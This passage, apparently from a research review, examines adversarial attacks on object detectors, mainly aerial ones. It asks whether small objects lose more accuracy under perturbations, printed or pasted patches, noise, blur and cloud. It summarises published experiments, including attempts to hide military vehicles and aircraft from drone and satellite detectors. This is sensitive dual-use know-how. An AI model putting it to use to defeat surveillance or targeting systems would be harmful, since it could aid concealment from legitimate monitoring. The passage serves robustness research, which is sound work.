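Small objects again lost the largest percentage of their score but the fewest points. Their percentage loss was at most 1.4 times that of large objects, a lower ratio than in most of the transfer results, but the gap appeared on all three detectors, which work quite differently. It also remained when Li, Chen and Hu replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with the more robust ConvNeXt-T. With this backbone, Faster R-CNN lost 62 per cent on small objects and 39 per cent on large ones.

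Li, Chen and Hu conclude that a detector's robustness on each object size depends on its clean accuracy on that size. In support of this, the sizes with the highest clean AP also have the highest AP under attack. But small objects kept a smaller share of their clean AP than larger objects did, so clean accuracy may not be the only factor. Li, Chen and Hu suggest that the parts of a detector designed to help with small objects may stop working properly under attack, though they didn't test this.

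Another attack raises only the position part of the loss. If small boxes suffer most from position errors, this attack should show the clearest size effect. Faster R-CNN showed almost none, with relative drops of 35 per cent for small objects, 34 for medium and 32 for large. For DN-DETR, the drops were 34, 25 and 16 per cent. The two detectors may differ because Faster R-CNN's position errors shrink with the anchor, whereas detectors in the DETR family express position as a fraction of the whole image.

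Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on clean images by 38 per cent for small objects and 23 per cent for large ones.

These experiments have no noise baseline either, but noise of at most 4 levels probably does little to a detector trained to withstand attacks of that size. Noise sensitivity is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the transfer experiment. These experiments are the better evidence that small objects are proportionally more vulnerable to a chosen perturbation, at least on detectors trained this way.

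### Are newer detectors more robust?

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, newer detectors lost much less AP than older ones. Later benchmarks suggest that this depends heavily on the attack.

Winter and colleagues compared four attacks on seven detectors trained on COCO, using photographs from PASCAL VOC. The most effective attack, OSFD, distorts the features inside a detector rather than aiming for a particular wrong output. The table gives the relative drops in mAP for attacks computed on YOLOv3.

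| Detector | EBAD, limit of 30 levels | OSFD, about 7 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 72.5% | 90.7% |
| DETR | 53.9% | 89.5% |
| YOLOX | 12.1% | 84.3% |
| DINO | 4.5% | 27.3% |

YOLOX, a YOLO detector from 2021, looks robust under EBAD and fragile under OSFD, although OSFD makes smaller changes to individual pixels. DINO held up much better under both. It is a detection transformer, which relates distant parts of an image directly instead of only through neighbouring cells. But when Winter and colleagues computed OSFD on Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone similar to DINO's, DINO's loss rose to 40.2 per cent. DINO may therefore seem robust partly because it has so little in common with the detectors that attackers usually start from. Li, Chen and Hu likewise found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone.

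Winter and colleagues didn't report results by object size, and Nguyen and colleagues used only EBAD to compare sizes. These two studies therefore don't show whether small objects also lose proportionally more under OSFD.

DETR's apparent robustness also depends on the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues computed EBAD on DETR itself, its mAP fell by only 8 per cent, the smallest white-box loss among seven detectors. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked DETR with ten steps of PGD under the same limit of 10 levels. AP on COCO fell from 42.0 to 9.5, a loss of 77 per cent. The same perturbations did about as much damage to three other versions of DETR, but only 55 per cent as much to Faster R-CNN. Being a transformer evidently doesn't protect a detector from an attacker who knows that detector or a closely related one. Nazeri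 and colleagues didn't separate their results by object size either.

Winter and colleagues also tested which attacks are most useful for adversarial training. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on different sets of attacked images and measured its mAP.

| Training images | Clean test | OSFD test | EBAD test, limit of 50 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD, limit of 50 levels | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
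| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The mixture gave nearly the best protection against both attacks and lowered the score on clean images by less than 3 points. However, Winter and colleagues seem to have computed the test attacks on the original detectors, so the results may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defended ones. For example, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reported an AP of 41.5 under attack for its defended detector, but Li, Chen and Hu cut it to 0.7 with the same pixel limit by taking smaller steps. The results are also not broken down by object size, so it is unclear whether the mixture protects small objects as well as large ones.

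The broadest test so far is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), whose detection part, DetecBench, evaluates 61 detectors under white-box attacks. It found that accuracy on clean images had risen over the years while robustness lagged behind. A few recent detectors, including GLIP, DINO and RTMDet, did relatively well under attack, but only with large backbones.

DetecBench records AP for small, medium and large objects on COCO, but its main analysis uses only overall mAP, on the grounds that the measures are strongly correlated across detectors. That is reasonable for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show that small and large objects lose the same share of their AP. If every detector lost half its AP on small objects and a quarter on large ones, the correlation would be just as strong as on clean images. The benchmark also tests the detectors under several kinds of random noise, so its records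 may already contain most of the data needed to compare the effects of noise and attacks by object size.

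## Perturbations spread over whole aerial images

The best evidence that small objects lose proportionally more detection accuracy under attack comes from the ground-level photographs in COCO. The effect could be stronger in aerial images, which contain smaller objects and more background. Several groups have attacked aerial detectors with perturbations spread over the whole image, but they usually report one score for all objects or one per class. For VisDrone, DOTA, DIOR and AI-TOD, it is hard to find AP under these attacks broken down by object size or flying height.

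Researchers who attack aerial detectors have mostly studied patches. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) lists 15 attacks on remote-sensing detectors, and 12 of them change only part of the image. Its benchmark tests classifiers with whole-image attacks such as PGD, but tests detectors only with patches.

### What overall scores can show

Dai et al., who distorted the shape of predicted boxes, also ran ordinary whole-image attacks for comparison. The table gives mAP for four of their detectors. The iterative attack takes ten steps and changes pixel values by at most 6 levels.

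| Detector and dataset | No attack | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (small version), NWPU VHR-10 | 90.4 | 58.3 | 7.1 |
| YOLOv4, DIOR | 71.7 | 43.5 | 2.5 |
| YOLOv5 (medium version), DIOR | 73.1 | 46.1 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv5 (large version), DIOR | 73.9 | 48.7 | 4.8 |

The last column shows that changes of 6 levels are enough to make an aerial detector nearly useless when the attacker knows the model. Like the near-total losses on COCO, this result doesn't show whether small objects are more vulnerable. The one-step attack, however, left YOLOv4 with 61 per cent of its mAP on DIOR, so breaking down the remaining detections by object size could show a difference.

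Dai et al. report AP by class, a rough stand-in for object size, for YOLOv4 on NWPU VHR-10 after the iterative attack. AP did not consistently rise with size. Vehicles kept an AP of 0.3, ships 1.8 and aircraft 6.6, but bridges, harbours and basketball courts, all much larger than vehicles, kept 0.02 or less. Without the clean AP for each class, we also can't work out how much each one lost.

Overall mAP can hide a size effect because it gives every class the same weight, however many objects the class contains. DOTA-v2.0 has 18 classes, and 69 per cent of its objects are small vehicles. If a detector has an AP of 75 on every class, and an attack makes it miss every small vehicle without affecting the other classes, the detector misses more than two thirds of the objects, but mAP falls only from 75 to about 71.

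DOTA labels small and large vehicles as separate classes, and both often appear in the same image, so AP for these two classes under attack would give a rough comparison by size. *FFA* (2024) tests its attack on seven detectors using DOTA but reports only mAP over all 15 classes of the dataset's first version.

AI-TOD would be even better, because researchers who use it already report AP for four sizes. *Similarity Distance-Based Label Assignment for Tiny Object Detection* (2024) defines them as very tiny (2 to 8 pixels), tiny (8 to 16), small (16 to 32) and medium (32 to 64). However, AP for the tiniest objects is low even before an attack. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, an SSD detector scored 13.5 on medium objects and 1.0 on very tiny ones. Detectors have improved since 2021, and Sun, Yang and colleagues reached an overall AP of 24.4 in 2026,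 but relative drops for the tiniest objects may still mean little.

Studies of attacks on drone trackers also don't break down their results by object size. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* limits its perturbation to 0.025 of the pixel range, about 6 levels on a 0–255 scale, and tests it on video from VisDrone, UAVDT and other collections. It reports precision and success rates for each dataset. Because this kind of tracker follows one object at a time, the results would be easy to sort by that object's size.

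### Vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres

The closest substitute for a comparison by object size is a comparison by distance, filmed from the ground. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) used a public collection of videos of nine vehicles, from a pickup truck to a tank. Each vehicle drives around a circle 100 m across, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 m from the camera in steps of 500 m. For the main experiment, they trained YOLOv3 on daytime footage from a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat.

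At the same zoom, a vehicle photographed from 4,500 m is 4.5 times shorter in the image than from 1,000 m and covers about a twentieth of the area. The paper does not give the sizes in pixels.

The attack is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. Van Lier and colleagues computed the pattern to make YOLOv3 detect no objects. They had full knowledge of the detector and used only frames of vehicles at 1,500 m. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 levels. They then added the same pattern to the videos from the other seven distances.

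| Distance | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Relative drop | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86 | 9 | 89.94% | 77 |
| 2,000 m | 81 | 5 | 93.56% | 76 |
| 2,500 m | 69 | 15 | 77.82% | 54 |
| 3,000 m | 48 | 8 | 83.85% | 40 |
| 3,500 m | 50 | 8 | 83.77% | 42 |
| 4,000 m | 40 | 1 | 98.60% | 39 |
| 4,500 m | 10 | 0 | 100.00% | 10 |

(The paper's abstract puts the median drop above 95 per cent, but the median of these seven figures is 90.)

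The relative drop does not rise steadily with distance. It is largest at 4,500 m, but it is lowest at 2,500 m and higher at 1,000 m than at 3,500 m. The number of points lost is largest for the nearest vehicles. At 4,500 m the detector missed nearly everything even before the perturbation, so a drop of 100 per cent amounts to only 10 points.

The dip in the middle may come from the way the researchers trained the pattern. They randomly resized the training images to between 75 and 150 per cent, which can make a vehicle at 1,500 m appear as large as one at 2,000 m or 1,000 m, so the training covered that whole range of sizes. The pattern did more damage at those two distances than at 2,500 to 3,500 m, where vehicles were smaller than any in the training images. At 4,000 m and beyond, vehicles were smaller still, yet almost no detections survived, perhaps because the detector's confidence in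 those vehicles was already close to the threshold.

Distance makes a vehicle look smaller, and several kilometres of air also reduce its contrast with the background. In the toy model, lower contrast lets an L∞ attack remove a larger fraction of the score, whatever the object's size.

As a control, the researchers tested random noise with the same limit of 8 levels, which lowered mAP by only 0.85 per cent on average. As another, they shuffled the pixels of the trained pattern, which keeps its values but destroys their arrangement, and mAP fell by 16.14 per cent. The shuffled pattern may have done more harm than random noise because training tends to push pixel values to the limit, while uniform noise is mostly well below it.

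Although the noise results are averages over the seven distances, they still limit how large the drop at each distance could be. The drops under random noise had a standard deviation of 6.03 percentage points, so with seven values, no single distance can have lost more than about 15 per cent. Sensitivity to random noise therefore explains little of the damage at any distance, whereas it may explain much of the damage in the COCO experiment. The TNO experiment is good evidence that distant vehicles are vulnerable to a chosen perturbation, but not that they are more vulnerable than near ones.

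In a further test, the researchers computed a new pattern on two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, and applied it to the other seven. The attack was weaker in visible light, which left more room for differences between vehicles. The pickup truck, probably the smallest of the seven, lost 96 per cent of its mAP, while the BTR-70, an eight-wheeled troop carrier, lost 55 per cent and the 2S3, a self-propelled gun, lost 65 per cent. These results are consistent with a size effect, but the pickup also resembles the SUV used to compute the pattern, and its clean mAP was only 52, compared with 92 and 95 for the two larger vehicles.

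A weaker attack would also have made the comparison by distance more informative. When van Lier and colleagues chose their limit, they found that a pattern of at most 4 levels lowered overall mAP from 59 to 39, and one of at most 6 levels lowered it to 16. But they broke down the results by distance only for the limit of 8.

The attack also depends heavily on knowing the detector and the camera. The pattern for daytime infrared lowered mAP by 39 per cent on night-time infrared images and by 29 per cent on visible-light images, where each image type had its own detector. The pattern for visible light lowered mAP on infrared images by only 7 and 2 per cent.

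### The case that small, crowded targets are hard to attack

*DBI-Attack* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that the small, crowded vehicles in drone images are hard to attack, because they have few pixels to change and the perturbations meant for neighbouring vehicles may interfere with each other. The smallest vehicles in UAVDT cover about 29 pixels, or 87 colour values, which does seem very little to work with.

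In this scenario, the attacker breaks into the wireless link between a drone and its ground station and alters the frames in transit. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 10 levels on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, using 10,102 UAVDT images. To attack three other detectors, they combined the perturbations from these two and adjusted the weights by querying the target detector up to 20 times. One version of the attack is meant to make the detector misclassify vehicles, for example a car as a bus, and another is meant to make it detect vehicles that aren't there. The table gives mAP.

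| Detector | No attack | Wrong classes | Invented vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (known to the attacker) | 73.7 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (known to the attacker) | 69.2 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| RetinaNet | 67.6 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| SSD | 71.7 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 69.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such targets are difficult to attack. On the two known detectors, ordinary PGD did nearly as well as the specially designed attack, leaving mAP 0.4 points higher on YOLOv3 and 3.6 points higher on Faster R-CNN, so success there did not depend on the special design.

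The attack's design mattered much more when the attacker did not know the detector. On SSD, a standard iterative attack with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, lowered mAP only from 71.7 to 61.6. Adapting the step size lowered it to 12.2, and adding the losses for position and confidence lowered it to 5.3. The standard attack therefore transferred poorly, but the reason may be unrelated to object size. Perturbations often transfer poorly to unknown detectors on ordinary photographs too, and the researchers did not run the same test on images of large objects.

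The experiment also includes EBAD, the attack that Nguyen and colleagues used on COCO. On UAVDT it lowered the mAP of the three unknown detectors by 61 to 73 per cent, whereas Faster R-CNN lost about 15 per cent on COCO under the same limit of 10 levels. This difference can't be attributed to small objects, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. UAVDT has only three classes, all of them vehicles, so a detector may confuse them more easily. Nguyen and colleagues also took their feedback from a detector other than the ones they were testing.

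The disagreement is partly about what counts as a successful attack. In the example images, EBAD made many small vehicles disappear when it was supposed to change their class, and so did the mislabelling version of TOG, the attack that van Lier and colleagues adapted. *DBI-Attack* treats this as a failure because it aims to make the detector report a bus where there is a car, but someone who wants to hide the car would consider it a success. Small vehicles may be hard to get mislabelled because it is so easy to make the detector miss them, although a few example images are weak evidence for this.

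### Which pixels the attacker may change

*DBI-Attack* argues that a small vehicle offers too few pixels, which is reasonable if the attacker may change only the vehicle. However, its experiment changes the whole frame, including the surroundings that fill most of a feature cell's receptive field. The near-total losses are consistent with an attacker reaching a small vehicle through its surroundings, but the experiment cannot show how much the surroundings contributed because it has no version confined to the vehicles.

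In crowded scenes, each pixel can affect the detection of many vehicles. If vehicles stand 10 pixels apart in both directions, a receptive field 71 pixels wide contains about 50 of them. A change that lowers the confidence for one vehicle may raise it for a neighbour, so interference is a reasonable concern. However, the low scores suggest that a single perturbation can work against most vehicles at once. This is probably easier because the attacker wants the same result for all of them.

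A limit on the whole image also does not determine how the perturbation is divided among objects. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) shows an example in which a small car contains a large share of the visible changes, and proposes fitting the perturbation to each object instead, because people might otherwise notice the attack. The division also matters when comparing objects by size, since two objects in the same attacked image may have been changed by quite different amounts. Reporting the average change inside each object's box would reveal these differences.

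*FFA* changes only the pixels of detected objects, and argues that objects take up so little of an aerial image that changing the rest wastes effort. In one experiment on UCAS-AOD, a collection of aerial images of aircraft and vehicles, the attack was meant to make detectors report aircraft as basketball courts and vehicles as athletics grounds. It worked significantly better on the aircraft, which are usually larger. This supports the idea that small objects are harder to manipulate through their own pixels.

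The difference has other possible explanations. *FFA* attributes it to the detectors' higher accuracy on aircraft. The two groups also had different target classes, and one may be easier to imitate than the other. Finally, *FFA* counted detections of the target class at an IoU threshold of 0.75, which is strict for small boxes. A vehicle could have been detected as the target class but not counted because its box had shifted slightly.

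The method also attacks only objects that the detector reports with at least 0.75 confidence. This excludes the objects closest to the detection threshold, which should be the easiest to hide. If many of these are small, the experiment makes small objects look more robust than they are.

The two views are therefore compatible. An attacker may find it easy to hide a small vehicle by changing its surroundings, but hard to get it classified as a bus using only 29 pixels.

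### Noise, blur and cloud

Sensor noise, camera movement and weather also degrade aerial images, and in principle each should affect small objects differently. Random noise should affect small objects more than large ones, as it does in the toy model.

Blur removes an object's contrast once it is wider than the object. Suppose that camera movement smears the image over b pixels in the direction in which an object is w pixels wide. If b is smaller than w, the middle w − b pixels keep their full contrast. If b is larger, the highest contrast left anywhere is

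m · w ÷ b

A blur 8 pixels wide leaves a car 4 pixels wide with at most half its contrast, while a truck 12 pixels wide keeps its full contrast across its middle 4 pixels.

Uniform haze reduces the contrast of every object by the same factor, whatever its size, because it mixes every pixel with the same grey. If the camera is tilted, however, distant objects lose more contrast because there is more haze in front of them. Broken cloud acts more like a patch of fixed size, since it can cover a whole car but only part of a large building.

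The most detailed measurements on aerial images come from He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the DOTA-v1.0 test images. In a separate test, they added clouds from real satellite images to the clean test images. The table gives the share of clean AP that 11 detectors kept, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

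| Corruption | Share of clean AP kept |
|---|---|
| Noise | 27–35% |
| Blur | 50–58% |
| Weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness, spatter) | 62–73% |
| Digital (such as compression and pixelation) | 64–69% |
| Added clouds | 79–86% |

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* found a similar ranking on DOTA. Random noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did the most damage, while rain, snow and fog did relatively little.

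This order is consistent with small objects accounting for much of the loss, since noise and blur should hurt them most. But the strengths of different corruptions are not comparable, and heavy noise may be worse than light fog for objects of every size. The noise also reached the detector at full strength because He and colleagues cut the corrupted images into tiles rather than shrinking them. Shrinking an image averages out much of the noise, although it also makes the small objects smaller.

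There is little direct evidence on how object size changes the effect. In one example image, He and colleagues noticed that clouds affected the detection of planes less than that of small vehicles. In another, with artificial snow, all the detectors missed objects or detected ones that weren't there. The researchers thought this was probably because the detectors are weak on small objects, but they do not report AP by size or by class. *NIRNet* (2025), a detector designed to cope with cloud, comes with a version of DIOR with several levels of cloud, but its reported gain of 2.16 points is again in overall mAP.

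Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used a design better suited to the question in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, although they studied drones filmed from the ground. They added ten strengths of artificial fog to the same frames, so that only the fog varied, and sorted the drones into three sizes. Overall mAP fell by 96 per cent between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. They expected fog to disproportionately impair detection of drones smaller than 50 pixels, measured as the square root of the box's area. Fifty pixels is still large for an object in an aerial image, and only 27 of their 280,067 labelled drones were smaller than 10 pixels.

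Researchers could also increase an attack's strength, ε, in small steps and record the value at which the detector loses each vehicle. This would give each vehicle detected in the clean image its own measure of robustness, even in datasets where AP on the smallest objects is close to zero.

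## Patches on and near objects seen from the air

An attacker who lays a printed pattern on a car roof or the ground cannot control how many pixels it covers in the image or what colours the camera records.

Many experiments avoid this problem by pasting the pattern into existing images. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* lists several aerial patch attacks that researchers tested only digitally. A pasted pattern often scales with the target's bounding box, whereas a printed sheet has a fixed size in metres. Sun, Cheng and colleagues also call their attack on DIOR a patch attack, but it requires access to the image, so we can learn little from it about printed sheets.

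### How height changes a pattern

A square pattern 1 m wide on the roof of the 4.5 m car is about 37 pixels wide in an image taken from 100 m, where each pixel covers 2.7 cm. After the detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the pattern is about 4 pixels wide. From 200 m, the pattern is about 18 pixels wide before shrinking and about 2 pixels wide after.

The pattern covers about 12 per cent of the car in all four cases, so it would fool the toy detector equally well from any height, but so would a plain dark sheet. Against a real detector the arrangement of colours matters, and fewer pixels record that arrangement as height increases. A pattern of 37 × 37 pixels has about 4,100 colour values, while one of 4 × 4 pixels has 48.

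Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss of detail as a ratio:

pattern cells per image pixel = cells across the pattern × ground sample distance ÷ width of the pattern

In one example, a 2 m decal is 256 cells wide and each image pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. Each pixel is therefore about 7 cells wide and averages roughly 50 cells into one colour. However finely the decal is printed, it is about 36 pixels wide in the image the detector receives.

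Other changes are harder to calculate. A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a screen can show. Shade and haze change the contrast, and a slightly blurred lens blends neighbouring pixels. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a vehicle in a Californian desert, where glare and dust kicked up by the vehicle also altered the recorded pattern.

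Attacks on satellite images face tighter limits. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, note that one image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 km, so an attacker couldn't plausibly make subtle changes to the whole scene and would have to alter a few modest-sized areas instead. Some satellites also record light outside the visible range, which the available materials may not reflect as the attack requires.

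### Printed sheets on and beside cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first tests with printed patterns, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with full knowledge of the model, filming a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from 60 m. They printed a 1,189 × 841 mm sheet for the car's roof and three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, for the ground around the car.

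The researchers measured the objectness score, YOLOv3's confidence that a box contains any object. The table shows the share of this score that remained with the pattern in place, for two cars parked in the sun.

| Car | Sheet on roof, street (40 m) | Strips around car, street (40 m) | Sheet on roof, car park (60 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 25% | 43% | 51% |
| White | 29% | 75% | 75% |

On the street, the roof sheet worked about as well in the shade, where the two cars kept 26 and 20 per cent of their scores. It also worked while the cars were moving, when they kept 34 and 29 per cent. A blue car standing in the shade in the car park kept 21 per cent.

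Both cars in the table kept far more of their score when filmed from 60 m than from 40 m. This may be because height weakens a printed pattern, but the site, camera and pattern also changed.

Tests with the same patterns pasted into photographs suggest that printing and filming caused the loss of effectiveness. On the street, the pasted roof pattern lowered objectness by 71 per cent, about as much as the printed one. In the car park, the pasted pattern lowered it by 88 per cent, but the printed one reduced it by only 49 per cent on the grey car and 25 per cent on the white one.

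Covering part of a car with any pattern also lowers its objectness score. When Du and colleagues pasted random patterns onto the roofs, the score fell by 29 per cent on the street and 51 per cent in the car park. The printed sheets on the grey and white cars in the car park therefore did no better than a pasted random pattern. The researchers report no test with a printed random pattern, which would have shown how much of the physical effect came from simply covering the roof.

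A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. In one example image, unaltered cars in the car park scored above 0.9. A car that keeps 75 per cent of such a score still scores about 0.68, above the researchers' threshold of 0.5.

Preparing the patterns for simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in sunlight made them less effective. On the street, the roof pattern prepared this way lowered objectness by 60 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the ordinary pattern. It did slightly worse even on test images with simulated weather (56 per cent against 62).

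### Whether the best place is on the car or around it

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, conclude that the best placement for a patch differs between digital and physical tests. In their digital test on the street images, a patch around the car lowered objectness by 86 per cent and one on the roof by 73 per cent. In the physical tests, the roof patch did better.

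The physical results are those Du and colleagues published in 2021, so the only direct physical comparison between roof and ground is still the one on two parked cars in the table above. The digital ranking depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof pattern was slightly stronger, lowering the score from 56.2 to 6.0, while the pattern around the car lowered it to 7.5.

Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern on the ground suffers more from small errors in placement, from changes of viewpoint and from objects that block the view, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. This is plausible for such narrow strips. Du and colleagues trained their detector on COWC, an aerial collection in which each pixel covers 15 cm, and describe their own photographs as similar. At that scale, a strip 20 cm wide covers little more than one pixel, so laying it 15 cm out of place shifts it by a whole pixel. (The printed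 backgrounds that hid model aircraft in the two contextual attacks filled much more of the surrounding area.)

### Printed patterns that failed

Hartnett and colleagues found their printed patches "entirely ineffective". They computed the patches on four versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on ordinary photographs and three trained further on satellite, aircraft or low-flying drone images. They then placed printed copies in scenes with a Jeep and had a drone film the Jeep driving around a desert property, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They ran all four detectors on every image with a printed patch, including the detector that the patch was meant to fool.

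They suspect the change in scale was the main cause. A patch 160 pixels wide in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels would cover 48 × 48 m on the ground. Printing it at a practical size means giving up most of those pixels.

Hartnett and colleagues' experiment differed from Du and colleagues' in the images used to compute the patterns, as well as in height. Du and colleagues used hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park where they later tested the patterns, while Hartnett and colleagues used existing image collections. One collection resembled the test footage because the same operator had filmed another vehicle in the Californian desert with the same equipment. The satellite and aircraft images were much less similar. Hartnett and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can't expect a pattern to work at a new site, but weaker evidence about an attacker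 who can photograph the site first. They also judged some of the results by eye and did not vary the conditions systematically.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera mostly used simulated aerial images, in which the decal had a fixed physical size and had to fit on one flat panel of the vehicle. They compared each decal with a control of the same size. On four detectors, the adversarial pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control, so most of the apparent effect came from having any object on the roof. The decals worked somewhat better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

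The test with printed decals found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate found in simulation. It could only rule out rates above 13.3 per cent.

### Patterns pasted to fit each target

Pasted patterns that scale with the target have produced much larger effects. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, studied how to hide large military assets, such as aircraft, that are hard to cover with a camouflage net. They pasted patterns onto aircraft in DOTA images and ran YOLOv2, whose details they knew. They treated the detections on unaltered images as correct, so the clean AP was 100 by definition.

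| Pattern width and position | AP with random pattern | AP with adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the box, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| One tenth of the box, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| One fifth of the box, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The smaller pattern covers only 1 per cent of the box, and a random pattern of that size had little effect. The smaller pattern therefore worked almost entirely because of its arrangement of colours. The larger one hid more aircraft, but nearly half of its effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The researchers expected a printed version to work similarly but did not test one. They also did not separate the results by aircraft size.

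When the researchers shrank the pattern they had computed at one fifth of the box to one tenth, it lowered AP by only 23.6 points more than a random pattern did. The pattern computed at one tenth lowered AP by 56.2 points more than a random one. A pattern made for one size can therefore lose much of its effect at another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the same printed sheet on different aircraft.

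In *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that a pattern of fixed size is too small to affect a large aircraft but can cover a small one completely, so that nobody can tell whether the pattern itself had any effect. Their method, Patch-Noobj, pastes one pattern onto all aircraft and scales it to the size of each one. It lowered YOLOv3's AP for aircraft from 93.1 to 44.9 on DOTA, from 88.1 to 64.2 on NWPU VHR-10 and from 92.0 to 71.8 on RSOD.

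The pattern also worked on detectors that Lu and colleagues had not used to compute it, though less well. On DOTA it lowered YOLOv5's AP from 97.2 to 73.7 and Faster R-CNN's from 81.5 to 61.0. But the comparison doesn't include a random pattern of the same size. In Adhikari and colleagues' experiment, a random pattern alone caused a drop of up to 48 points, so covering the aircraft could explain much of the decline here. Lu and colleagues also don't report whether the scaled pattern worked equally well on small and large aircraft.

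In a side experiment, they varied the number of cells in the pattern before scaling it to the aircraft. A pattern of 10 × 10 cells left an AP of 62.3, compared with 54.8 for 20 × 20 and 44.9 for 30 × 30. Finer patterns were slightly less effective than the 30 × 30 one. A coarse pattern can thus still do harm, but less than a more detailed one. The 1 m pattern from the drone example, at 4 × 4 pixels, is coarser than any they tried.

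### People, cars and buses in VisDrone

In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) also pasted patterns onto drone images, taken from VisDrone, and scaled each pattern to 30 per cent of the target's box. A pattern computed on the small version of YOLOv5 hid 78 per cent of the cars that this model had previously found. On three other versions, which differed in size or in how their training began, it hid 69 to 79 per cent. All four versions have similar necks and heads, so the test doesn't show how well the pattern would transfer to a different design.

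Shrinking the pattern from 30 to 20 per cent of the box reduced its success rate on the original model from 78 to 41 per cent.

The researchers note that people are very small in these images, so the results by class allow a rough comparison by object size. The table gives AP for the small model under a pattern meant to hide all four classes.

| Class | No pattern | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern | Further drop from random to adversarial |
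|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 53 | 3 | 94% |
| Cars | 87 | 70 | 27 | 61% |
| Trucks | 46 | 14 | 3 | 79% |
| Buses | 64 | 25 | 9 | 64% |

AP fell the most for people, and again on the large version of YOLOv5. This is some evidence that small objects are easier to hide when the pattern scales with them. But smaller vehicles did not consistently lose more AP, since trucks lost more than cars. People also differ from vehicles in shape and in how much their appearance varies.

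The researchers removed every object that covered less than 0.05 per cent of the image, so that each remaining object had room for a pattern. In an image of 640 × 640 pixels, this cutoff is about 205 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels on a side. Some of the remaining objects are small by the COCO definition, but the comparison excludes many of the people and distant cars in VisDrone.

### The same patch from 50, 70 and 90 metres

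Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison by height in *EVD4UAV*. They photographed vehicles from almost directly above at 50, 70 and 90 m, and labelled 90,886 of them in 6,284 images. They pasted one pattern onto the roof of each vehicle, making it 50 pixels wide at 50 m, 40 at 70 m and 30 at 90 m. A printed sheet 50 pixels wide at 50 m would have measured 36 pixels at 70 m and 28 at 90 m, so the pasted patches closely imitate one of fixed physical size, but are slightly too large at the two greater heights.

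The table gives mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5, first without a pattern and then with one computed on the same detector.

| Detector | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0 → 17.5 | 94.7 → 29.0 | 95.7 → 51.1 |
| DETR | 95.2 → 50.7 | 93.1 → 73.9 | 91.5 → 87.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.2 → 33.7 | 98.9 → 10.0 | 99.1 → 74.5 |

The pattern did the least damage to all three detectors at 90 m, where the vehicles were smallest. The only exception to the trend is YOLOv8 at 70 m. A random pattern left mAP at 90 or more at every height, so covering the roof explains little of the damage. More than half of the labelled vehicles come from 90 m, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the weaker effect there.

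The YOLOv8 pattern also grew weaker with height when tested on the other two detectors. It lowered DETR's mAP to 31.3 at 50 m, 53.9 at 70 m and 86.2 at 90 m, which is lower than DETR's own pattern achieved.

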